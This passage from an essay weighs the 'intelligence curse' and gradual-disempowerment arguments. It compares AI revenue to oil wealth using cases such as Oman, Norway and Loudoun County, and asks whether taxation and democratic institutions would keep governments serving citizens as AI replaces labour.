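Both sides can use these figures. The government can afford to support people who lose their jobs, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), but it also depends more on a small number of companies. Drago and Laine expect governments to tax these companies more as they grow. But they think competition between countries will discourage governments from sharing the money, because a country that paid everyone a basic income could fall behind. Such taxes may also be hard to pass. In California, billionaires' money helped defeat a wealth tax and pass a ban on similar taxes. National taxes are harder to escape than state taxes, and a national government could also own part of the industry. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*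 (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes both taxation and ownership of capital among the possible responses.

Drago and Laine then compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse, and the corruption that windfalls brought to Brazilian municipalities suggests that the revenue causes some of this neglect. But outcomes vary widely among Drago and Laine's own examples. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and autocrats ruled both. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109.

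Several resource-rich countries have also stayed democratic. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per resident. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. One reader commented that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. That objection is fair, but it weakens the comparison between AI and oil as much as it weakens the claim that good institutions protect democracy.

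Loudoun County is a closer test, though a small one. By some measures it gets a larger share of its revenue from data centers than Norway gets from oil, and the data centers require almost no work from its residents. The county has still paid for schools and cut tax rates, because residents elect the supervisors. But those residents have good jobs elsewhere and pay more than half of local taxes, so nobody knows how the county would treat them if they had no jobs and paid no taxes.

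Drago and Laine give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. AI will not run out, so a government never has to prepare to do without it. AI could also replace soldiers, police and officials, whose refusal to obey has often limited what rulers can do. The second reason is more serious. Oman's rulers expanded public services partly because they feared revolt, and a government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less reason to fear one.

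The last premise is that votes and courts will also fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic and political systems undermine each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on politics to get rules that let them replace more. The lobbying over state AI laws already shows some of this. But in 2026 voters blocked data centers in dozens of towns, most of the candidates AI groups backed in close races lost, and a federal judge let the NAACP's case against xAI continue over the Justice Department's objections.

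These results show that explicit control still works, but they come from a time when companies and governments still need people's labor. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that nobody has seen one kind of control operate without the other. Today's evidence therefore can't refute their argument, but it also gives the argument limited support.

Critics dispute the forecasts' assumptions about AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual-disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted progress. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that its scenario seems to need progress to stop after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. People keep their economic value if progress stalls earlier, while the behavior of AI systems may matter more than tax incentives if it continues.

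The shift of income and revenue toward capital is the best supported of these steps. The claim that democracies would then stop serving their citizens has much weaker support, and the claim that people could never reverse this has weaker support still. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much governments rely on AI companies for revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average wealthy country in 2022, so governments are still far from relying heavily on AI companies. It would be more worrying if governments cut schools and health care while their revenue from AI was rising.
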